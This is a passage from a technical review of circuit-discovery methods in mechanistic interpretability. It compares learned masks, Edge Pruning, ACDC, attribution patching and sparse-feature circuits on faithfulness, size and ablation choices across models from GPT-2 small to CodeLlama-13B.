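D is the KL divergence. F is 0 if the distributions have no token in common. If the model gives a token a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 89%, F for that token is 0.94.

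### How faithfulness grows with size

To see what the size penalty does, Mondorf and colleagues trained masks for copy and repeat at five values of λ:

| λ | Copy: faithfulness | Copy: kept fraction | Repeat: faithfulness | Repeat: kept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.228 | 2.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.833 | 10.5% | 0.734 | 13.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.943 | 13.3% | 0.951 | 19.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.992 | 16.2% | 0.982 | 32.4% |
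| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 | 29.8% | 0.994 | 64.8% |

The copy curve bends at about 16% of the model's neurons. Each extra percentage point adds about 0.017 to faithfulness between λ = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but only about 0.0005 between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The last 0.007 of faithfulness takes roughly 2,100 more neurons, which nearly doubles the circuit.

The repeat curve bends at a larger size, about 20% of the model, and beyond that point further gains in faithfulness require much larger circuits. Raising faithfulness from 0.982 to 0.994 doubles the circuit to almost two thirds of the model, which hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

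So a λ that suits copy may not suit repeat. Even for copy alone, the bend doesn't determine the right λ, which depends on the circuit's purpose as well as the model. Raising fidelity from 0.992 to 0.999 removes about seven eighths of the remaining divergence. That matters to someone who wants to predict the model's output closely, but much less to someone looking for the main route from input to output.

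The type of error also changes along the curve. At λ = 10⁻³, the copy circuit's average KL divergence from the model is 0.687. If the damage were equal on every token, the circuit would give each of the model's tokens a probability of about 50%, and faithfulness would be 0.69. The actual score is 0.833, so some tokens must be nearly intact and others badly wrong. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the divergence is 0.120, which would mean about 89% on every token and a faithfulness of 0.94, almost exactly the reported score. The larger circuit seems to be right nearly everywhere but a little less sure than the model. (This calculation assumes that the model is almost certain when it copies and that the divergence puts the model's distribution first.)

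The sizes in the table are not the smallest possible. The copy circuit trained at λ = 10⁻⁴ has 2,043 neurons, which add a penalty of 0.204 to its divergence of 0.120, for a total of 0.324. The circuit trained at λ = 10⁻⁵ has 2,488 neurons and a divergence of 0.015, so its total at λ = 10⁻⁴ would be only 0.264. If the training loss was close to the reported divergence, training at λ = 10⁻⁴ therefore missed a mask that was better by its own objective. The same happened at λ = 10⁻³. Gates that locked too early could be the cause.

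Some of the extra neurons at the other end of the table may do nothing. The gates started slightly open in the main copy and repeat runs, and a penalty of 10⁻⁶ may be too weak to close the useless ones.

### Ten circuits on their own tasks

| Operation | Model accuracy | Circuit accuracy | Faithfulness | Kept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 100% | 99% | 0.94 | 13% |
| echo | 100% | 93% | 0.96 | 15% |
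| repeat | 94% | 86% | 0.95 | 20% |
| reverse | 99% | 96% | 0.96 | 16% |
| swap | 100% | 94% | 0.95 | 16% |
| shift | 99% | 95% | 0.95 | 16% |
| append | 85% | 75% | 0.90 | 34% |
| prepend | 83% | 73% | 0.93 | 39% |
| remove_first | 98% | 97% | 0.99 | 28% |
| remove_second | 100% | 92% | 0.92 | 16% |

Accuracy is the share of answers in which every token is correct, which partly explains why circuits with similar faithfulness can differ in accuracy. The copy and repeat circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.94 and 0.95, but accuracy falls by one point for copy and eight for repeat.

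Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations engage more of the model. The comparison is not quite fair, because they trained the six single-string circuits with λ = 10⁻⁴ and the four two-string circuits with a weaker penalty of 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, copy keeps 16.2% and repeat 32.4%, about the same as remove_second and append respectively. Among the two-string operations, the difference between prepend and remove_second is probably real. Circuits tend to keep more when their gates start higher, yet prepend kept 39% with gates that started at 0, compared with 0.05 for remove_second.

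The copy circuit keeps about 18% of the neurons in the encoder, 24% in the decoder's cross-attention and only 4% in the rest of the decoder. Mondorf and colleagues expected this, since copying mostly means moving the encoded input to the output. But the proportions are almost the same in the reverse circuit, at 25%, 23% and 5% respectively. The pattern therefore reflects how this model divides work between encoder and decoder more than it reflects copying.

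### What an average over tokens hides

Running each circuit on the other operations' data shows that average faithfulness can be misleading. The copy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copy and swap have different answers.

The average is high because swap moves only two symbols. For a five-symbol string, a circuit that only copied would get the three middle symbols and the end marker right, which is four tokens out of six, or a score of about 0.67. The copy circuit gets 16% of the swap strings completely right, presumably because some examples have the same answer under both operations. For instance, swapping twice restores the original string.

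Echo is an even clearer case. The copy circuit scores 0.74 on echo and gets none of the strings right.

The same dilution affects the scores of circuits on their own tasks. Most tokens of an echo answer need only copying, so a faithfulness of 0.96 on echo is weak evidence that the circuit is faithful on the final, doubled symbol, the only token that distinguishes echo from copying. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case across prompts as well as the average, and in a task with long outputs the same advice applies to the tokens within each answer.

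The copy circuit may have scored only 0.01 on swap because it lacks the neurons for swapping, or because of how Mondorf and colleagues ablated the other neurons. They fixed the switched-off neurons, about 87% of the total, at their average values for copy inputs, which may have pushed the model towards copying. Zero ablation does not use these averages, and the copy circuit still scored only 0.03 on the differing tokens under it, so the averages are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

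Some circuits transfer to other operations. The repeat circuit copies with 90% accuracy, the echo circuit with 83% and the swap circuit with 65%, while the copy circuit cannot repeat or echo at all. Mondorf and colleagues ask whether the repeat, echo and swap circuits use a copy operation. The repeat circuit scores 1.00 at the tokens where copy and repeat differ, so it stops after one pass when the instruction is "copy". It must still be responding to the instruction word, even though its training data contained only "repeat".

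The nested examples may explain this. A repeat circuit has to count how many times "repeat" occurs, whereas a copy circuit can ignore the instruction, because copying twice gives the same result as copying once. This cannot be the full explanation, because a reverse circuit also has to count but never copies correctly.

Of the circuits for two-string operations, the prepend circuit does best on other tasks, with 64% accuracy on append and 88% on remove_second. The append circuit has 0% accuracy on prepend.

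### Shared neurons

Mondorf and colleagues compared circuits by intersection over union (IoU), the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Most pairs score between 0.20 and 0.30, and circuits for operations with similar functions overlap more.

Two circuits will share some neurons by chance, and large ones will share more. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit facts in language models, compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large with random sets of the same sizes and found that the real circuits overlapped substantially more. Mondorf and colleagues give no such baseline, but one can estimate it from their kept fractions. Two random sets with kept fractions p and q have an expected IoU of about

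pq / (p + q − pq).

All the circuits also keep many cross-attention neurons and few in the later decoder MLPs, which raises the overlap further. The last column allows for this by drawing the random neurons separately from each module:

| Pair | Reported IoU | Random, same size | Random, same size in each module |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse and swap | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| append and prepend | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
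| copy and prepend | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The reverse and swap circuits clearly share more neurons than chance would predict, but the copy and prepend circuits hardly do. This weakens the claim by Mondorf and colleagues that the copy circuit is largely embedded in the others. The copy circuit shares 42% to 57% of its neurons with each of the others, including 52% with prepend, but a random 39% of the model would be expected to contain 39% of the copy circuit.

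Overlap also doesn't guarantee shared ability. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift have IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 with each other, but the best result any of them achieves on another's task is 27%, by the swap circuit on reverse.

### Joining two circuits

If circuits are reusable modules, putting two together might produce something new. Mondorf and colleagues took the union of two masks, so that a neuron is on if either circuit includes it. Neurons outside both circuits stay at their averages for the first circuit's task. The arrows show accuracy before and after joining:

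| First + second circuit | First circuit's task | Second circuit's task | Largest gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | 86% → 69% | 96% → 10% | echo: 6% and 0% alone, 78% together |
| swap + reverse | 94% → 60% | 96% → 45% | shift: 7% and 0% alone, 33% together |
| swap + repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% | reverse: 27% and 12% alone, 56% together |
| shift + echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% | copy: 16% and 83% alone, 94% together |
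| reverse + echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% | swap: 1% and 8% alone, 27% together |

The echo result is striking because neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do echo on its own. Mondorf and colleagues see such gains as a sign of some modularity. They suggest that adding the reverse neurons shifts the repeat circuit's activations into a region where the model performs echo, which makes it somewhat worse at repeating.

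A simpler explanation is that the union is bigger. It keeps about 28% of the neurons, compared with 15% for the echo circuit, and the full model does echo almost perfectly. Keeping more neurons might restore the ability, whichever neurons they are. The paper reports no control for this, such as adding an equal number of random neurons to the repeat circuit and testing it on echo. Size can't be the only factor, however, because the same union stays at 4% on swap and 0% on shift, which the full model also does well.

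In all five unions, the first circuit's task keeps a larger share of its accuracy than the second's. A union treats its two masks alike but takes its ablation values only from the first task, which suggests that these averages carry information about which operation to perform. The gap could also come from differences between the tasks themselves, and running each pair in both orders would test this. If the averages do carry this information, a mean-ablated circuit consists of its neurons plus thousands of constants that help set the task, and the mask lists only the neurons.

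### Zero ablation finds different neurons

Mondorf and colleagues repeated the search with zero ablation, which supplies no task averages. Four of the ten operations show the range of results, with mean ablation first in each pair of figures:

| Operation | Kept fraction | Faithfulness | Circuit accuracy | IoU of the two circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 13%, 8% | 0.94, 0.75 | 99%, 71% | 0.19 |
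| repeat | 20%, 16% | 0.95, 0.79 | 86%, 23% | 0.32 |
| remove_second | 16%, 11% | 0.92, 0.91 | 92%, 92% | 0.23 |
| prepend | 39%, 37% | 0.93, 0.92 | 73%, 70% | 0.54 |

For the single-string operations, zero ablation gave smaller and clearly less faithful circuits. Their neurons are hard to compare because a poor circuit may be missing some. The two circuits for remove_second avoid this problem because they are equally accurate and almost equally faithful, each under its own ablation value, yet they share less than a quarter of their combined neurons.

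The zero-ablation circuit is smaller than the mean-ablation circuit, and only 36% of it lies inside the mean-ablation circuit. One might expect it to contain the whole mean-ablation circuit, because it needs both the parts that vary with the input and the constant signals that mean ablation already supplies. The random seed is an unlikely cause, since Mondorf and colleagues report that repeated searches with the same ablation value returned the same mask. They conclude that the parts excluded from a circuit shape its behaviour as much as the parts it includes.

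The ablation value also changes which tasks seem related. With mean ablation, the repeat circuit has 90% accuracy on copy and 6% on echo. With zero ablation, it has 1% on copy and 55% on echo, which is higher than its 23% on repeat itself. The evidence for a copy operation inside repeat therefore depends on using mean ablation.

### Cost and missing parts

Training the base models took about 12 GPU-hours. The masks took about 4,700, including failed runs, debugging and the search for good settings. A single mask takes far less, but the total shows how much compute can go into choosing λ, the starting value, the learning rate and β_max for each task.

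Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one small model on one artificial dataset and that results may differ for larger models and more varied tasks. They argue that a controlled dataset suits a study of modularity and that the method would extend to other models.

The first limitation the paper lists is completeness. Existing tests for it require a lot of computation on circuits of 2,000 to 6,000 neurons, and the paper proposes adding a completeness term to the loss in future work. A partial check that needs less computation, similar to the one in DiscoGP's loss, would be to switch off only the copy circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still copy.

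## Learned masks against other search methods on language models

The string-editing results do not show whether a different search would have found smaller circuits that were just as faithful. On language models, researchers have compared trained masks with ACDC's greedy removal and with attribution patching. These comparisons are evidence about mask training in general, because their masks use hard concrete gates or other relaxations instead of continuous sparsification.

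### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and attribution patching on four tasks. Two were versions of IOI, with one sentence template and with 30. The third was the later-year task, and the fourth was predicting a pronoun, such as "he" after "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't". Earlier work had scored circuits on the examples used to find them, but Bhaskar and colleagues used separate test examples, including 36,084 for the 30-template IOI task. They used counterfactual ablation and measured faithfulness by the KL divergence from the full model, where 0 is a perfect match.

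On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods for larger circuits and slightly more faithful for smaller ones. On the other two tasks it was much more faithful. For 30-template IOI, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2%, and ACDC's smallest circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that tasks with one template, or a choice between "he" and "she", are simple enough for methods that judge each edge separately.

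They also varied the number of IOI examples, with every circuit keeping about 3.4% of the edges and every run on one H100 GPU:

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL 0.92, 5.2 hours | KL 0.88, 11.3 hours | not run |
| Attribution patching | KL 3.47, 21 seconds | KL 3.66, 43 seconds | KL 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | KL 0.25, 46 minutes | KL 0.22, 49 minutes | KL 0.20, 51 minutes |

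Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the number of examples because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. It uses each example about 480 times when given 200 examples, and most examples once when given 100,000. At the rate in the table, ACDC would take roughly four months on 100,000 examples.

Edge Pruning is the fastest method at that size, but its speed matters less because the extra examples did not improve attribution patching's scores. Anyone using attribution patching could stop after 200 examples, which take 21 seconds. The problem with attribution patching is the quality of its scores.

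The comparison gives Edge Pruning two advantages. Edge Pruning trains on KL divergence, which is also the metric used for scoring, while attribution patching has to rank edges by a different metric. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested only the plain version of attribution patching, without the averaged slopes that Hanna and colleagues introduced at about the same time.

### A model with 13 billion parameters

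Bhaskar and colleagues then ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which is over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts that contained only an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples. "Agreement" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer.

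| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Both circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe them as matching the full model's performance. Their accuracy is within three points of the model's, but they agree with the model less often than this suggests. The instruction circuit gives a different answer on 10% of prompts. If it always answers "True" or "False", a net loss of 2.75 points means that it gets about 6.4% of prompts wrong that the model gets right, and about 3.6% right that the model gets wrong. Accuracy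 counts the second group as successes, even though the circuit fails to reproduce the model's answers on those prompts.

Two random sets of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average, so an overlap of 653 is strong evidence that the circuits share mechanisms. But each circuit loses accuracy on the other kind of prompt, and the shared edges alone perform even worse. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a full explanation requires additional components.

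A thousand edges are also hard to interpret. In one small region, the researchers found a head that attends from "and" or "or" to the term before it, and a later head that attends from the next term back to the operator. They suggest that this pair evaluates the expression, but say that confirming it would need further interventions. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. The study shows that mask training can work on a model as large as CodeLlama-13B, but it doesn't show that mask training works better than other methods, because none were run on that model.

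### Smaller units and zero ablation

Haider and colleagues compared their multi-granular pruning with three other methods on GPT-2 small:

| Method | IOI: KL | IOI: logit difference | IOI: accuracy | Pronouns: KL | Pronouns: logit difference | Later year: KL | Later year: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2.447 | −0.181 | 0% | 0.148 | 2.564 | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 3.618 | 95.2% | 0.070 | 3.983 | 0.044 | 97.0% |
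| DiscoGP | 6.687 | 8.750 | 93.1% | 5.090 | 5.375 | 2.812 | 61.5% |
| Multi-granular pruning | 0.466 | 5.012 | 95.8% | 0.337 | 4.735 | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The test for DiscoGP was harder than the others because it set everything outside the circuit to zero. DiscoGP's circuits still gave the right name or pronoun more than 90% of the time but did badly on the later-year task.

On IOI, DiscoGP has the highest logit difference and by far the worst KL divergence. A divergence of 6.687 means that the circuit's token probabilities are typically about 800 times too low, when tokens are weighted by their probability under the full model. DiscoGP's loss explains much of this, because it favours overconfident circuits. Such a circuit may perform the task very well but match the full model's output poorly.

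Multi-granular pruning is less faithful than Edge Pruning on all three tasks by KL divergence, though only slightly on the later-year task. Its advantage is in the heads and neurons it removes. It kept 24% of the attention heads for IOI, 22% for pronouns and 6% (nine heads) for later years, and it removed between 60% and 91% of the neurons in each of the two MLP stages. The paper reports that the other methods removed almost no neurons, but Edge Pruning and attribution patching treat each MLP as a single unit and cannot remove part of one. The comparison therefore shows that many neurons inside the surviving MLPs are unnecessary for these scores, but not that Edge Pruning selects poorly among the edges available to it.

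Multi-granular pruning used at most 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 17.6 GB for DiscoGP, 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for attribution patching. (DiscoGP used 2.8 times as much, slightly less than the "at least 3×" in the abstract.) Attribution patching used so much because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch, which the method does not require. Multi-granular pruning took 350 seconds. Haider and colleagues list 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning and 21 for attribution patching, but these times match those in the earlier paper by Bhaskar and colleagues, so they may come from different hardware.

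The low memory use let them search for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on one 40 GB GPU. The IOI circuit they found kept 9% of the heads but 72% of the MLP blocks. They ran no other method on that model.

### A benchmark across circuit sizes

A comparison at one circuit size can depend on which size the researchers choose. Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to avoid this. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, it takes circuits C_k at ten kept fractions k, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and computes the faithfulness f of each. This is the version scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, with the logit difference as the task metric. The two final scores are areas:

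CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task more strongly. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model and rises with any departure from it.

Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson, was the only method in the original benchmark that trained a mask. It came close to the best CMD score on IOI but did much worse on multiple-choice questions, and it needed too much memory to run on the larger models. Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall.

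A competition in 2025 added eight methods from three teams. One team, which included Mondorf and Plank, used attribution scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's gates, then averaged the trained scores with those from three attribution methods. Another team kept attribution but selected edges more carefully. It recomputed the scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores changed sign, and chose among the rest with a solver instead of simply taking the largest. The table below gives some of the results for the two smallest models, with CMD first (lower is better) and CPR second (higher is better). The scores for uniform gradient sampling come from Mueller and colleagues, and the rest from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

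| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| Attribution, averaged slopes | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Attribution, careful selection | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03, – | 0.03, – | 0.20, – |
| Edge Pruning started from attribution | 0.03, 2.37 | 0.02, 1.71 | 0.07, 1.16 |
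| Average of attribution and Edge Pruning | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |

Attribution with careful selection has the best CMD on IOI. The average that includes Edge Pruning has the best CMD on multiple choice, and it leads or ties on CPR in all three columns. The organisers concluded in November 2025 that there was no clear winner, but they left the leaderboard open, so later entries may have changed the order. No entry with a trained mask has a score on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

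On CMD, training the gates barely improved on the attribution scores used to initialize them. This result can be reconciled with the wide gap that Bhaskar and colleagues found, because MIB gives small circuits little weight when it computes CMD. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, while circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for only 1.4% of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034, about the same as most of the GPT-2 scores in the table. Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC appeared when 1% to 4% of the edges were kept, a range that hardly affects CMD.

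A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 2.43 means that the circuits have a much larger logit difference than the model. One series of circuits cannot have both a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, because CMD is always at least |1 − CPR|, which is 1.43 here. The two scores must belong to different circuits built from the same edge scores, presumably by ranking edges on signed values for CPR and on absolute values for CMD. Neither score therefore measures how faithful the high-CPR circuits are.

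### Attribution first, or a learned search

Attribution can also shrink the search before mask training begins. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) discards the edges with the lowest attribution scores, uses the remaining scores as starting values, and runs Edge Pruning on what is left. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 6% of the edges kept, this took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The hybrid had a KL divergence of 0.188 and a logit difference of 3.42, compared with 0.190 and 3.48 for Edge Pruning.

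The first step can remove edges that matter only in combination, and the second step cannot restore them, so Gu and colleagues set a lenient threshold. The final circuit kept the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Attribution patching alone lost some of these heads when used to find a small circuit. The researchers have tested only this task and model, and have not yet tuned the threshold.

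*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one policy for many tasks, to try to avoid starting a new search for each. The policy is a network that chooses which edges of GPT-2 small to cut next. It starts from the 3,000 edges with the highest attribution scores and can cut up to 30 at a time, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. It receives a reward for each cut that makes the circuit smaller, and a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness here is 1 − KL/KL_empty, where KL_empty is the KL divergence with every edge cut.

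Khadka trained the policy on twelve tasks, four versions each of IOI, later years and Python documentation, then froze it and applied it to seven new tasks. Its circuits scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with 480 to 1,175 edges. Brief further training on each task reduced them to between 290 and 700 edges. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long kept a median of 1.65 times as many edges, so the policy had learned something about pruning from the original tasks that carried over to the new ones.

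With a target score of 0.9, ACDC found smaller circuits than the trained policy on nine of ten tasks, but it never reached the target on the tenth. Its IOI circuit had 211 edges, compared with 1,000 for attribution with averaged slopes and 1,123 for the policy. The policy's IOI circuit also scored higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.90 for ACDC, and some of its extra edges may account for the difference. A search with the trained policy takes about 2,500 runs of the model, usually fewer than ACDC, but the extra training on a new task adds about 40,000 runs. Khadka does not claim that the policy saves computation overall, and did not include a trained mask in the comparison.

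### How the scoring can change the order

ACDC looks much stronger in Khadka's results than it did against Edge Pruning, where it had a KL divergence of 0.92 on IOI even with 3.4% of the edges. The 211 edges are less than 0.7% of the graph. But Khadka used 20 pairs of inputs for each task and treated different sentence frames as different tasks, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues required one circuit to cover 30 templates. The papers also measure faithfulness on different scales, and such differences can change a method's results even when its search stays the same.

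Miller and colleagues list six choices in any ablation test besides the metric: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which ablation value to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to remove the real signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two with the same combination. They rescored existing circuits instead of ranking search methods, but the shifts in score were larger than many of the gaps between methods.

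Changing the unit of ablation from edges to nodes could reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method returns ten edges among eight nodes, and another returns ten edges among five nodes. Scoring by edges keeps only those ten connections in each circuit, while scoring by nodes turns on every possible connection between the chosen nodes. Eight nodes in sequence have up to 28 connections, so the first circuit gains as many as 18 that its search left out. Five nodes have at most ten, so the second circuit gains none. The extra edges could raise the first circuit's score above the second's or, if they do harm, lower it below.

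The direction of the test matters for a similar reason. Miller and colleagues point out that when a test restores the circuit's original activations in a counterfactual run, the restored signal can travel through edges outside the circuit. A circuit missing an important connection could therefore pass this test but fail the usual one, which ablates everything outside the circuit.

MIB allows a direct comparison of the ablation values used during search. It always scores circuits with counterfactual ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it also searched with counterfactual ablation, but 0.29 when it searched with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since searching with counterfactual ablation resembles the test more closely. A trained mask also scored 0.03, so changing the ablation value made far more difference here than changing from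 attribution to a trained mask. A benchmark that scored with mean ablation might favour searching with mean ablation, though nobody has run that comparison on MIB.

Changing the metric has reversed the ranking of methods. In the experiments by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC beat the learned mask on the later-year task under KL divergence but lost to it under the task metric. In the table from Haider and colleagues, DiscoGP ranks last on IOI by KL divergence and first by logit difference. A task metric can also give a high score to a shortcut. The usual score for the later-year task is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years, so a circuit could do well by always answering "99". Bhaskar and colleagues added a second score that counts only the ten years on either side of the starting year. Haider and colleagues also wanted to prevent this shortcut, but their printed formula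 counts every year more than ten years later, so "99" still scores well.

### What a smaller circuit establishes

If two circuits have the same score on the same test, the larger one has more components than that score requires. The 30-template IOI result shows this for ACDC's circuit, and overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test used separate examples. The result doesn't show that Edge Pruning found the smallest circuit, or that its circuit describes the model better. A search that finds both copies of a duplicated mechanism will lose this kind of comparison to one that finds only one copy.

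Bhaskar and colleagues also tested one circuit for each of their four tasks by removing each of its edges in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. Some other edges had no effect on the full model but a small effect on the circuit, possibly because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. They advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model. Their test covered only edges that Edge Pruning had kept, so it could not detect important edges that the search had left out.

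## Masks over learned features and inside models trained to be sparse

Besides improving the search, researchers can get smaller circuits by applying the gates to learned features or by training the model itself to be sparse. Both approaches have produced circuits small enough to read in full, which is hardly possible when a circuit has a thousand edges between attention heads and MLPs.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to write an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, represents a single concept, such as "plural subject", which would make a mask over features easier to interpret than a mask over neurons.

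### Feature circuits in Gemma 9B

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method that scores features by integrated gradients and keeps those above a threshold. Integrated gradients are a form of the slope averaging that Hanna and colleagues applied to edges. The method needs three autoencoders in every layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers.

Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, instead trained masks by continuous sparsification. They used only four autoencoders, about ten layers apart, in the residual stream of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Later layers receive information only through the residual stream, so information in a closed feature cannot reach them by another route. Because the prompts followed templates, each token position could have its own gates and mean ablation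 values. They trained the masks to match the full model's logit difference.

An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly, so Marks and colleagues added the missing part back as an "error node". Caples and colleagues left these nodes out because a worse autoencoder leaves more information in them, and they object that the circuit then needs fewer features to reach the same faithfulness. With only four autoencoders, they could recover much of the model's performance without error nodes.

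Two of their tasks involve predicting the output of Python code. In one, the code looks up a name in a dictionary, and the model has to give the value or, if the name is missing, begin an error message with "Traceback". The other does the same with positions in a list. The third task is subject–verb agreement across a clause, as in "The carpenters that the dancers praise", which should continue with "are", and the fourth is IOI.

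On every task, the trained masks recovered more of the logit difference with fewer features than integrated gradients did. One circuit recovered 95% of it with fewer than 20 features across all four autoencoders. The gap between the methods was small on subject–verb agreement, but on the dictionary task integrated gradients recovered less than half of the logit difference.

Caples and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients keeps "orphaned" features. A feature in the first autoencoder is orphaned, and therefore useless, if the threshold removes the features in the second or third that would carry its information forward. Mask training can avoid this because the loss rises when that information is cut off. They demonstrated the effect in a toy model but have not yet confirmed it in Gemma.

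They then tested whether the model uses the features in its 55-feature agreement circuit. They removed five random sets of 14 features from both the circuit and the model, and the circuit and model often performed similarly. Removing all 55 from the model reduced the logit difference to zero, which is chance level. Five random sets are a fairly weak test, since Wang and colleagues found the worst gaps in the IOI circuit by searching for them. Integrated gradients did about as well when the researchers removed whole circuits from the model, and sometimes slightly better.

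The dictionary circuit relied on features that respond to any repeated token, whether or not it is a key, which suggested that the full model might mistake a repeated value for a key. To test this, Caples and colleagues reversed the dictionary, so that "Ethan" appeared as a value, and asked for `age["Ethan"]`. The correct answer is an error, but the model gave "Traceback" a probability of only 8% and "1", the first digit of Ethan's number, 66%. This fits their explanation, though a reversed dictionary might confuse the model even without the repeated name. Looking up an absent name in the same dictionary would distinguish between these explanations.

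The size of these circuits depends heavily on where the autoencoders are. In IOI, a name has to pass through all four, so the circuit needs a feature for that name in each one, even if the layers between them leave the name unchanged. Adding a fifth autoencoder would enlarge the circuit without changing the model. A reader of the post pointed out that a single autoencoder after the last layer could reproduce the output while revealing almost nothing about how the model computed it. Caples and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits show which representations matter, but not how or where the model computes them.

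Caples and colleagues chose mean ablation partly so that the circuits would not need features for information shared by every prompt, such as "this is Python". They describe the work as an interim report. A reader found an error in how the code calculates running averages, and its effect on the results is unknown.

### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the model itself sparse. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few residual stream coordinates, which they call channels.

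They also used very small units. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a step-function mask with mean ablation to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

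Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar loss on its training data. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Trained masks also found much smaller circuits than attribution did at every target loss, a difference the researchers call drastic, but the masks had the advantage of extensive tuning for each model and task.

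Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. In a dense model, ten channels feeding ten neurons have 100 edges, while the same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have only six. Two circuits with the same number of nodes could therefore differ 16-fold in edges. Still, a circuit with fewer edges is easier to trace by hand.

The clearest example closes a string in Python. A string that opens with `("` has to end with `")`, and one that opens with `('` has to end with `')`. The circuit works as follows:

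1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote. Each writes its result to a residual channel.
2. An attention head in layer 10 reads the first channel as its key and the second as its value. A head multiplies the key at each earlier position by the query at the current position to get a score, then averages the values, giving more weight to positions with higher scores.
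3. Where the string should end, the query is a positive constant. The score is therefore high at the opening quote and low elsewhere.
4. The head copies the value from the opening quote to the current position. A positive value makes the model output `")`, and a negative one makes it output `')`.

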